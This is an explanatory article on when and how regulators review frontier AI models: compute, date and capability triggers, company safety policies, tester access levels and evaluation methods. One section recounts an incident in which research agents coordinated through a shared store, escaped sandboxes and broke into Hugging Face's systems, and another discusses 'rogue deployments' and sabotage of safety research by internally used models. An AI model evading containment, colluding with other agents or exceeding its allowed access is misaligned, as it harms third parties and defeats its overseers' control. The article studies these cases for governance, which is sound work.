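# Mandated safety-evaluation checkpoints in frontier AI development

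## What a safety-evaluation checkpoint is

A safety-evaluation checkpoint is a point in the development of an advanced AI model when the developer must test the model and show the results to someone outside the company, either before work continues or while it continues. Testers look for dangerous abilities, such as helping a user troubleshoot a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and for signs that the model acts against its developers' wishes. Checkpoints apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability. Laws usually identify a frontier model by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. Engineers also use "checkpoint" in an unrelated sense, to mean a saved copy of a partly trained model.

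The timing of a checkpoint matters because a model can do harm, and its developer can commit to expensive choices, well before the model is publicly released.

### How a frontier model comes into being

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes AI development as a series of stages that overlap and often repeat. For outside review, it helps to separate seven stages: planning, pretraining, post-training, internal deployment, limited release, general release and later updates.

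During planning the developer chooses the training data, the size of the run, the data centre and its security, and can still change any of these easily. It can also remove examples containing dangerous knowledge from the data; failing to do so is much harder to correct later. Because the model does not exist yet, nobody can misuse or test it, and a reviewer has to work from forecasts. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) suggested testing predecessor or similar models at this point, to see how dangerous capabilities grow with size. Such forecasts can be wrong. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, argues for telling governments about training runs in advance, but concedes that surprises happen during training even with the best efforts of companies and outside experts.

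Pretraining is the long, expensive part. For weeks or months, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process an immense body of text, images and other data to produce a "base model" with broad knowledge. The developer can pause or adjust the run, but fully correcting a mistake in the data may mean starting again. The model can also now be stolen, because it consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who copies them can run it. The UK paper warned that possessing some models may be dangerous even if the developer never deploys them. In September 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) stated that no company yet met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level at which a company could probably thwart criminal gangs and insiders.

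Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on selected examples, reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, and alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specification. This needs less computation than pretraining but a great deal of human labour. Developers can change the model's behaviour fairly easily at this stage, for example by teaching it to refuse certain requests, without repeating the pretraining run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent capability gains increasingly to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use, so tests on a base model can understate what the finished model can do. Someone who stole the model at this stage would also get a much more useful tool than the base model.

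Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that made it, before or without public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, predicts that the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that develop them. Anthropic, for example, has already disclosed that its staff used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of development. During internal deployment, the company can still make changes fairly easily, because it controls every running copy and has no customers to warn. It can restrict the model's tasks, add monitoring or switch the model off.

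The possible harms at this stage are less familiar. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that a misaligned or compromised model doing AI research could manipulate safety studies, insert exploitable flaws into code or poison the training data of its successors. Employees could also misuse a powerful system that no outsider knows about. Their definition of internal deployment includes models already sold to the public if the company also uses them for sensitive work such as training or evaluating new models, so under it a public release does not end the internal risk.

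In a limited release, a small number of customers or outside testers get the model. By then the developer has usually added filters that block harmful requests and software that lets the model use tools, and it can adjust both without any retraining. Outsiders can misuse the model, but the developer knows who they are and can cut off their access. The UK paper recommended small-scale or reversible deployment before large-scale or irreversible deployment so that the developer has a chance to notice harm while it can still contain it.

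General release takes two forms. If the company keeps the weights and sells access over the internet, it can still tighten safeguards or withdraw the model, though withdrawal now disrupts every customer who has built on it. If it publishes the weights for download, it cannot recall them, and users can strip out the safeguards. Both forms allow misuse at full scale, but a reviewer who finds a problem after the weights are published can do little about it.

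Earlier test results may no longer hold after a model is updated. Developers keep fine-tuning released models and connecting them to new tools, which adds capability without a new pretraining run. If the company hosts the model, it can ship fixes as easily as improvements. The UK paper proposed fresh evaluations at regular intervals after deployment, especially after a major update.

As development proceeds, the cost of changing course and the amount of evidence both tend to rise. A regulator who steps in at the planning stage can influence almost everything but has almost nothing to examine, while one who waits for the launch can examine the finished model, but only after the company has spent the money.

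### Trigger, evidence, reviewer, consequence

A checkpoint has four parts:

- a trigger, the event or quantity that makes a review due, such as an amount of training compute, a date, a test result or a planned release;
- the evidence the developer owes, which may be test scores, a description of its security, a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) or the model itself;
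- a reviewer, who may sit in a government department, a testing institute or a private audit firm;
- a consequence, meaning what the reviewer or the state obtains and what happens to the developer's plans.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, illustrates a checkpoint's trigger, evidence, reviewer and consequence. The order set a provisional trigger of more than 10^26 operations of training compute, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data (Federal Register, 2023). The general threshold was about five times the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, according to Belfield's figures. As evidence, companies had to report current and planned training activities, how they protected model weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model as an adversary would. The reviewer was the federal government,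 acting through the Secretary of Commerce. The consequence was that the government received information on a continuing basis, but the reporting section gave it no power to halt a training run or a release.

Safety-evaluation checkpoints fall into three grades, according to what they let the state do. In the lowest grade, the state receives a report and learns what the company tested and wrote down. In the middle grade, the state's own staff can test the model, including with questions the developer did not think of or chose not to ask. In the highest grade, the state can stop the model.

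A hold point, a term from engineering inspection, is a checkpoint that work may not pass until the reviewer agrees. Belfield's 2024 paper sketches how lighter duties could grow into hold points before training and before deployment. Companies would first notify the government of a planned training run, then submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval before starting, as some high-risk biological experiments and rocket launches do. Before deployment, a "release gate" would let regulators decide whether to authorise release based on independent tests. Regulators could also ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further post-training.

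Belfield argues that the early assessment would be a small burden because companies already plan and check such runs in detail, and only a few companies carry them out, once or twice a year. This argument works well for paperwork but less well for approval, where the main burden may be an idle data centre and a later launch while the regulator decides. His scheme also assumes, as he openly states, that progress will keep depending on very large training runs. If better algorithms or decentralised training made such runs less important, regulators would lose the visible event he ties the review to.

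### Company checks, voluntary reviews and mandates

Developers do plenty of safety testing that no law requires. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, dates the first published company protocols to September 2023. These protocols describe how a developer will evaluate its models for severe risks and what safeguards it will apply. A check of this kind can have a precise trigger and a serious consequence, up to a pause in development, but the company sets the threshold, runs or commissions the tests and judges the result. Without an outside reviewer, such a check is not a checkpoint in the sense used above.

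In a voluntary review, government takes part by agreement with the developer. At the first AI Safety Summit, which the UK held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let the body now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) test their systems before deployment. UK AISI researches and tests models but has no regulatory powers. Six months later, Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited a Politico report that three of the four had not yet provided access. Such agreements can also leave gaps even when they work as intended. Under agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, obtained access to their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*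 (2026) notes that those agreements did not cover every frontier company or provide for publishing the results.

A mandated review is required by law, so the developer cannot decline it. But legal force does not determine how deep a review goes. The voluntary NIST agreements gave government testers access to the model itself, whereas Executive Order 14110, which was compulsory, yielded reports.

### From October 2023 to January 2025

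The UK paper, published on 27 October 2023, days before the Bletchley summit, used the word "checkpoints" in roughly the present sense, to mean testing at several points before, during and after training, and again after deployment. It also suggested that developers could tell government before training why a planned run was acceptably safe, send updates at each evaluation checkpoint during training, and share details of the model and its risks at deployment. The paper presented all of these practices as options and stated that it was not government policy. According to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, six companies published their own policies alongside it: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta.

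Executive Order 14110 followed three days later and made one item on that menu, reporting to government, a legal duty in the United States. President Trump rescinded the order less than fifteen months later, on 20 January 2025.

Between those dates, governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies from the United States, Europe, the Middle East and Asia signed at first, including Zhipu.ai of China, and four more joined later. They promised to publish thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. In the extreme case, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". On paper, that is as severe as the consequence of any hold point, but each company decides for itself whether its model has crossed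 a threshold.

The wording on timing was looser. According to the text reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, companies firmly promised to assess risks before deployment, but to do so before and during training only "as appropriate". They were also to share details too sensitive for the public with trusted actors such as their home governments, again as appropriate. The post is supportive but somewhat doubtful. It says that hardly anyone checks what company policies contain or whether companies follow them, and that the text unfortunately leaves out internal deployment.

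Belfield's 2025 paper tried to fill in the details about training. It proposed that before a training run begins, companies disclose its expected dates and compute, the model's expected capability, the security measures in place, and which outside testers would examine the model and for how many weeks. Belfield observed that until shortly before the paper, governments had first learned of powerful new models from company blog posts. He also thought it would be useful to compare the figures, because compute, data and duration should be roughly in line with predicted capability, and a mismatch would give officials a reason to ask questions.

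### The position in December 2026

Reporting duties have since returned by other routes. The European Union and several US states now require reports or audits from frontier developers. A US federal order of June 2026 invites companies to let agencies examine new models before release. This review is formally voluntary, though the Congressional Research Service also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to one frontier model. Bills in Congress would make pre-release review mandatory.

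Governments are therefore choosing among designs with little experience of any of them, and three questions are open. The first is how to design and time checkpoints, since there is little to examine early in development and little left to change by the end. The second is whether checkpoints produce substantive engagement, meaning exchange in which the reviewer learns something or the developer changes something because of the review. A company can satisfy a reporting rule with a document that no official reads closely. The third is whether customers, investors and the public see a model under review as a sign of trouble or as routine. A developer that expects review to look like an admission of danger has a reason to engage with the reviewer as little as the rules allow.

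## When in development the review falls

The trigger for a review can be an amount of training compute, a date, a result on a capability test, or a change in how the company uses the model. All four are proxies for whether the model has gained a dangerous capability since the last review, which nobody can observe directly without doing the review.

### Training compute

Compute is a convenient trigger because developers plan it in advance and can measure it during the training run. Rules use a fixed threshold, such as the 10^26 operations in Executive Order 14110, to set which models are covered, and a ratio, such as a fourfold rise since the last review, to set when the next review is due. Ratios usually refer to effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so that equal amounts correspond to roughly equal capability.

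The best-developed criticism of compute triggers is in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Ball, a policy analyst, and Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor. Their main example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and which the governor vetoed in September 2024. That month OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to reason at length before answering. o1 did much better than other frontier models at mathematics and coding. The far smaller o1-mini also beat many frontier models at coding, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly have missed it.

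One reason compute triggers miss this kind of progress is that post-training can add a lot of capability with little computation. Industry observers cited by Ball and Ramakrishnan put post-training at 10 to 20 per cent of a model's training compute in mid-2025. At 20 per cent, post-training brings total compute to only 1.25 times the pretraining amount, so a trigger set at a twofold, fourfold or sixfold rise cannot fire during post-training, however much capability it adds. The share may well grow, but even if post-training used as much compute as pretraining, the total would only just double.

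The other reason is that capability also depends on computation at the time of use. The same model does better on many tasks if it has longer to reason, and a developer can run hundreds of copies in parallel on parts of one problem. Neither changes the amount of computation used in training. A model can therefore pass its last compute-based review and become considerably more capable afterwards because its owner spends more on running it.

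Counting the computation used to develop a model is also difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computation that generated synthetic training data, the computation lost when a run fails and restarts, or an experimental technique that brought no improvement. The answers can decide whether the law applies. If a model uses 8.5 × 10^25 operations in pretraining and post-training makes up 10 per cent of the total, the total is 9.4 × 10^25, below a 10^26 threshold. If post-training makes up 20 per cent, the total is 1.06 × 10^26 and the model is covered. Different states could answer these questions differently, and a developer near the threshold has a reason to choose a counting method that keeps its model below it.

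Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that the most powerful models of the next few years will probably exceed any threshold drawn today. They treat this as a new problem, since the same threshold will then cover many models no longer at the frontier. But it also means that a fixed threshold can identify reasonably well which developers a law covers, provided someone updates it. The case for the ratio is weaker, because so much of the recent gain has come from sources that barely change it.

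### Dates

Scheduling reviews by date avoids the need to define compute or a new model, and everyone can tell when one is due. It also covers improvements that no other measure detects. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic measured progress in post-training by calendar time, explaining that it did not yet have a metric for the effect of those improvements.

The weakness of fixed review dates is that they do not depend on what happens in development. A developer may finish a much stronger model the day after a review, and the regulator would not learn of it until the next one. The developer must also write a report when little has changed. Because the dates are predictable, a company could avoid scrutiny by starting a risky experiment after one review and ending it before the next.

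### Capability results

A capability trigger requires a fuller review when a model does well enough on an earlier, cheaper test. Several companies screen models this way. According to METR's December 2025 survey of company policies, Microsoft first runs a "leading indicator" assessment, then examines more deeply only the models that show frontier capabilities. Magic, which builds coding models, promised a full system of dangerous-capability tests once its models scored above 50 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a public coding benchmark.

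G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, presumes that its model is below the danger level if it scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than another organisation's model that evaluators have already judged definitely below that level. This saves a great deal of work, but it assumes that a model with lower benchmark scores is also less dangerous, which may not be true of a model trained on unusual data.

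This kind of trigger comes closest to the real question, but it works only if the screening test is sound. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that if finding a dangerous property brings a developer under regulation, the developer has a reason not to look for it. They add that such properties are likely to emerge during training, when a model's abilities are hardest to establish. A rule can reduce the incentive not to look by requiring the screening test regardless of what the developer has found, for example at set dates, so that a developer cannot postpone the review by remaining ignorant.

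### Changes of use

The last kind of trigger is a decision by the company to let staff use the model, connect it to new tools, let customers fine-tune it, or release it. Such a decision is easy to date and leaves a record. It also changes the possible harm, since the same model is more dangerous with internet access than without. Public release is the most familiar example, and the 30-day window in the current US federal arrangement depends on it.

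Release comes late in development, however, and a rule that requires review earlier must carefully define what triggers it. Requiring a review for every small change to the weights or the surrounding software would be unworkable, while requiring one only for a "new model" would lead to disputes about what counts as new. Companies use qualitative terms to set the threshold. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework called for a further risk assessment when a later version had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", which left the developer to decide what was meaningful.

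Some harms do not result from any particular decision. Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue in *The Watchtower Imperative*, a paper mainly about how AI risks differ with a user's age, that dependence on a chatbot or the loss of a skill builds up over months of use. A test before release cannot find such effects, whenever it is held. This is a reason to continue monitoring after release, though it has little bearing on the risks of weapons and sabotage that prompted most proposals for checkpoints.

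### The intervals companies set for themselves

Companies published their own review schedules before any law required reviews during development. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to check for warning signs during training and to pause before a model became too capable for the security measures protecting it. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, used a twofold increase in effective compute as a trigger for review.

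By version 2.2, in May 2025, Anthropic's rule required a comprehensive assessment if a model represented a fourfold rise in effective compute over the last model to receive one, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. If neither condition was met, no further testing was necessary unless the responsible officer decided otherwise. Naver, a South Korean internet company, chose to run evaluations quarterly, or sooner if performance rose sixfold, and suggested using the amount of computing as an indicator of performance. Microsoft required screening assessments at least every six months, in addition to assessments during pretraining, after pretraining and before deployment.

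Developers have since dropped several of these numbers. The second version of OpenAI's framework, current when METR made its survey, replaced a fixed ratio with a list of events. It covered every frontier model the company planned to release, any agentic system that substantially advanced the frontier (including significant agents for internal use only), and significant changes in how an existing model was deployed. If OpenAI's forecasts pointed to severe risk before release, the company would "select an appropriate checkpoint during development". Google DeepMind likewise tied its assessments to a first external deployment and to later gains in capability, and said it might test at the end of a pretraining or post-training run.

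Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) introduced Risk Reports, which describe the safety of the company's models at the time of publication and Anthropic's view of the overall risk. The interval between reports is three to six months, according to an unofficial copy of the version 3 announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic has revised the policy four times since version 3 took effect in February 2026, and the current version is 3.4.

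The change may have been reasonable. By 2025 the ratios were poor measures of progress, for the reasons above, and a company that kept testing at fourfold intervals could have obeyed its policy while missing most of what mattered. But outsiders cannot check a phrase such as "appropriate checkpoint" as easily as a number. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve company policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18 per cent. They found that some revisions had made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification, and that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is adapting its policy sensibly or backing away from its commitments. The scores measure only written policies, and a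 company may test more often than its policy requires, but a regulator that wanted reliable timing would still have to set the schedule itself.

### How far apart reviews should be

Suppose a rule calls for a review at every r-fold rise in effective compute. Let C0 be the effective compute of the last model reviewed and C that of the finished new model. The number of reviews on the way is

ln(C/C0) / ln r,

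rounded down to a whole number. The formula counts how many times one can multiply C0 by r before passing C.

For a fiftyfold rise, a fourfold interval gives ln 50 / ln 4 ≈ 2.8, so two reviews fall during the rise. A twofold interval gives ln 50 / ln 2 ≈ 5.6, so there are five. The table adds the sixfold interval and shows when each review would fall in a 90-day run that uses computation at a steady rate.

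| Rise that triggers a review | Reviews on the way to a fiftyfold rise | Multiples of C0 at which they fall | Day of a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5 | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 | 4, 7, 14, 29, 58 |
| Fourfold | 2 | 4, 16 | 7, 29 |
| Sixfold | 2 | 6, 36 | 11, 65 |

Reviews spaced at equal ratios of compute cluster near the start of a run. With a fourfold interval, the second and last review comes on day 29, and the model then triples its compute over the remaining 61 days. A rule that spaces reviews this way therefore needs another review at the end of the run, whatever ratio it uses. The table also shows that fourfold and sixfold intervals differ little in the number of reviews, although the sixfold reviews happen to be better spread over the run.

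Calendar intervals need a different calculation, based on how fast ability grows. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that the length of task its models could complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, task length grows by a factor of 2^(t/4) in t months, or about 1.7 times between quarterly reviews, 2.8 times between half-yearly ones and 8 times between annual ones.

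A regulator can use these factors to work out how much margin it needs. Suppose officials consider a model dangerous once it can complete tasks that take a person 40 hours. With quarterly reviews, they would have to act when a model reached about 24 hours, because a model just under that mark could reach 40 before the next review. With half-yearly reviews they would have to act at about 14 hours, and with annual reviews at only five. Longer intervals save the developer some trouble, but part of that benefit is lost because the regulator has to intervene against weaker models. The calculation also assumes that the trend continues and that task length tracks danger. The second assumption is much less certain, because a model may get better at writing software for months without becoming more useful to someone building a weapon.

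### Whether training stops for the test

A review during training takes days of testing, and the chips stand idle if the run pauses for it. Three halts of five days each add 15 days, or 17 per cent, to a 90-day run. The developer can avoid this delay by saving a copy of the model and testing it while training continues, but if the tests take seven days, the run advances by 8 per cent of its full length before the result arrives.

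That 8 per cent is an average over the run, and it understates the change early on. In the fourfold example, testers would take their first copy on day 7, when the model had used four times C0. By day 14 it would have used almost eight times C0, so the results of a seven-day test would describe a model with about half the compute of the one then in training. At the second review, on day 29, compute would grow by only about a quarter during a test of the same length. If progress depends on ratios of compute, early tests need to be quick or the run needs to pause for them, while later tests can overlap with training with less loss of accuracy.

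If computing time were the only concern, continuing to train during the test would always be the better choice. A halt is certain to waste the idle days, whereas continuing wastes them only if the test goes badly and the developer has to discard the work. The reason for a halt must therefore be that the model could do harm during those days. Until recently, harm from a model that nobody was yet using seemed a remote concern, since a model in pretraining only predicts text. In reinforcement learning, however, developers now train models by setting them tasks on real computers with real tools, and in the summer of 2026 this led to an attack on another company.

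### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is a model working through a task on its own, with tools such as a command line. On 26 August OpenAI published its account of the break-in, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a longer technical report. The same day, METR, an independent safety organisation, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, another such organisation.

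The trouble began during training. In May and June OpenAI was training several research models it did not plan to release. The models attempted tasks inside sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that in many cases were not allowed to reach the internet or one another. On 12 May an agent that was missing a file left a note for other agents in a software store the sandboxes shared. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. By 26 May agents had found a flaw in the store that let them reach the internet.

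People at OpenAI saw parts of this at the time. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team observed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The store failed under the load on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it, closed the known gaps and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, but the leaders in charge of the response did not yet understand why the message board mattered.

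A day later, agents had rebuilt the board and regained access to the internet. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents that used the board during the period it studied and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which compromised parts of the company's production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and linked it to the attack the next day.

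Most of the usual triggers would have missed this:

- A review before public release would never have fallen due, because OpenAI did not intend to release the model that drove the attack.
- OpenAI describes that model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, another of its models that took part in the tests. A fourfold rise in compute over GPT-5.6 Sol would probably not have occurred.
- Sixty days passed between the first note and the break-in at Hugging Face. A quarterly review on a fixed date has about a two-in-three chance of landing in a window of that length, a half-yearly review one in three, and an annual review one in six.
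- A trigger based on test results would have come too late, since the attack took place during the test.

The incident is therefore the clearest case so far for a review before internal testing and use. Such a review would need different evidence from the usual kind, because few results exist before the first test. A reviewer can instead examine the test environment and ask what the model will be able to reach, who is watching and who can stop it. In July the answers would have been informative, because OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards so that the test would reveal the models' full ability. It also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests, although it used them on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring system, as it stood after the incident, would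 have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

An advance review might still have let the test go ahead. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, and the agents escaped by combining flaws that nobody knew about. An outside reviewer with a few days and a description of the network would probably not have found them. A reviewer could have learned by asking that monitors were missing, but it is less certain that anyone in June would have delayed the test because of it.

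A review "before internal testing" may also come too late. The first note dates from a training run, eight weeks before the tests that led to the attack. A trigger that fit these facts would require review when a model first receives tools connected to shared systems, whether for training, testing or work. OpenAI's new rules come close to this. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the company now requires monitoring of the models' reasoning during all reinforcement learning and all evaluation that involves tools. It also paused some training while it strengthened its research environments.

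Warning signs could also trigger a review. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Under a rule that made unauthorised internet access a reportable event, the late-June decision would not have been left to the staff on call. OpenAI has since required responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. No outsider takes part in that decision, so it remains an internal check.

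The evidence about the earlier weeks comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that the company had asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, but says virtually all the transcripts it reviewed dated from 7 July or later. Its three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and did not examine the events in training or the company's own investigation. The independent inquiry therefore did not cover why nobody stopped the work in May or June, the question that matters most for timing.

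### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan respond to the failures of triggers with a more radical proposal. They would regulate the companies that make AI models instead of trying to pick out the dangerous models. Their sample text covers any developer that spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The duties would extend to everything risky the developer does, including how it guards its algorithms and vets its staff.

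Ball and Ramakrishnan compare two American regulatory traditions. A drug changes little after it leaves the factory, so regulators approve each drug. A bank's products can turn from safe to risky overnight if the bank's own processes fail, so regulators supervise the bank. They argue that frontier AI is more like banking because many of its risks do not lie in any single model. A foreign state might steal a training method, or an insider might sabotage a safety system. A capable model without dangerous biological knowledge might work alongside a weaker one that has it.

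The Hugging Face incident, which happened a year after their paper, fits this description well. The attack depended on a shared software store, monitors that were not running, a warning that did not reach the right people, and hundreds of agents pooling their work. A reviewer who examined one copy of the model in isolation could have missed all of this.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that companies regularly disclose any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies they have found in the models they are training, storing or deploying. Between these regular disclosures, companies would also have to disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or risk of severe harm, whether it concerned a new model, an altered one or a new way of combining old ones. Anthropic's current policy takes a somewhat similar approach, under which one analysis might cover a broad category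 of models so that each release does not need its own.

METR has already tried a voluntary version of a review that isn't tied to releases. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start small ones, but not ones robust against serious efforts to shut them down. It expected that robustness to increase substantially in the coming months. This was a good forecast of the kind of thing that would go wrong, and a review tied to releases would have given METR no reason to investigate it.

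The pilot also shows the limits of periodic review. Its assessment window closed on 16 March, some weeks before OpenAI began the training runs that led to the attack, and METR tentatively planned the next round for late 2026. The model responsible was created and taken out of use between the two rounds. Another weakness was that any company could withdraw silently before it approved the use of its private information.

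Supervision of a company therefore still needs triggers between its regular dates. Ball and Ramakrishnan's scheme has one, the "major decision", which requires someone to judge whether the expected gain is substantial. This is easier to administer than a legal definition of a new model, but it brings back the uncertainty about capability that made model-based triggers unsatisfactory, and the developer makes the judgement first. The difficulty grows if the state wants power to stop anything, because a hold point, unlike year-round inspection, must attach to a specific act, such as starting a training run or giving a model access to the internet.

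A spending threshold has gaps too. A developer might split its spending among several subsidiaries, though Ball and Ramakrishnan point to existing legal tools for treating related firms as one. Evasion would also be conspicuous with so few companies at the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer for systems behind the frontier. If dangerous abilities become cheap, a firm that spends far less than $1 billion could produce a model capable of helping with a biological weapon, and a rule aimed at the largest companies would not cover it. Better algorithms, which Ball and Ramakrishnan rightly say will erode compute thresholds, would erode this one too, although a company's total budget probably changes more slowly than the cost of any one model.

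The two approaches can be combined. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves consider a law that covers any developer with at least one model trained using more than 10^26 operations and imposes duties on the whole company. The compute threshold would then only determine which developers are regulated, which it does tolerably well. Regular reports would cover gradual change, and a short list of acts would trigger an early review. Connecting a new model to tools and shared systems for the first time would be among the most important of these acts.

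## What is examined, and how far the tests can be trusted

An outside review of a frontier model covers what the model can do, how it tends to behave and how well its safeguards hold. The developer owns the model, the computers it runs on and the records of its training, so the reviewer relies on the developer for almost all the evidence. How far anyone can trust the results depends on the science of testing and on what the developer hands over.

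### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts outside access into three levels, each combining access to the model, information about it and time to work.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send prompts and read the outputs and written reasoning; use versions without refusal training; switch filters off | Standing instructions to the model, topics in and left out of the training data, how the filters work and perform, the developer's assertions about its own tests | At least 20 business days |
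| AL2, "grey-box" | Also fine-tune the model, change how it picks its words, and see the probability it gives each one | Also the settings and tool connections used in deployment, and a detailed account of the developer's testing methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3, "white-box" | Also inspect the model's internal activity and examine the filters directly | Also the make-up of the training data, full internal test reports and the thresholds at which filters act | More than 20 business days |

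The levels are meant to specify what counts as "appropriate" access, which the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for but doesn't define. Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 today, but they knew of no outside tester who had used AL3 access to test a model with unpublished weights. In practice, testers have had less time than even AL1 calls for. The Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

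Developers have some good reasons to limit testers' access. The probabilities a model gives to each word can reveal its size and design, and a tester who studies the filters closely learns how to defeat them. Charnock and colleagues answer that testers can work through an interface that never releases the weights, or in a secure room at the company. These arrangements deal with much of the security problem but take up the developer's staff time.

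### One evaluation, step by step

Testing begins with a choice of model version. A developer has many saved copies of a model in training and often several finished variants, including a "helpful-only" version that it has not trained to refuse harmful requests. Testers want this version because when a model refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, they can't tell whether it could have done so. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received both the final model and a "railfree" version.

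The reviewer also needs a record of what changed between the version it tested and the version the company will use, since a model can change a lot during a 20-day test. A developer can also leave a model out of the process. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies its risk assessment to models the company has released. It covers internally deployed models only in some cases, and only for the risk that they get around oversight.

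The next step is elicitation, in which testers try to bring out the most the model can do. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before February 2025, describes the usual methods. Testers rewrite prompts, adjust settings such as the randomness of the output, fine-tune the model on relevant examples, break its safeguards, and build software that gives it tools or queries it repeatedly. They can overstate a model's ability if they tune these methods on the tasks they later use for scoring, so AISI uses separate tasks for each.

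Fine-tuning requires AL2 access, and everything else requires skilled staff and time. The developer usually knows which prompts and software suit its model and can keep this knowledge to itself, though OpenAI did give METR a guide to setting up Codex, its coding software. AISI admitted that it had a long way to go before it could claim to match a well-motivated attacker. A low score is weaker evidence than a high one because the testers may simply not have found the right method.

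AISI uses four kinds of test for dangerous capabilities:

- In automated tests, the model answers questions or completes short tasks in a field such as biology. Another model grades the answers using criteria written by experts, and AISI calibrates the grader against human scores.
- In agent tests, the model works through a long task with tools. It may have to break into a target computer and find a hidden piece of text.
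- In expert red-teaming, specialists spend time probing the model themselves. This gives a deeper picture but covers less ground, and usually they try each scenario only once.
- In human uplift studies, researchers compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. These studies come closest to measuring real danger, but they are slow and need careful design.

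AISI described a plan to run these tests in tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a report. If they turn up something concerning, testers spend another one to two weeks on manual elicitation and some red-teaming. A significant jump in capability leads to full red-teaming and perhaps an uplift study, which can take several more weeks. Because concerning results lead to longer testing, testers are most likely to run out of time on the models that most need close study. The first two tiers could use up all 20 business days, and a one-week window has room for little beyond the first.

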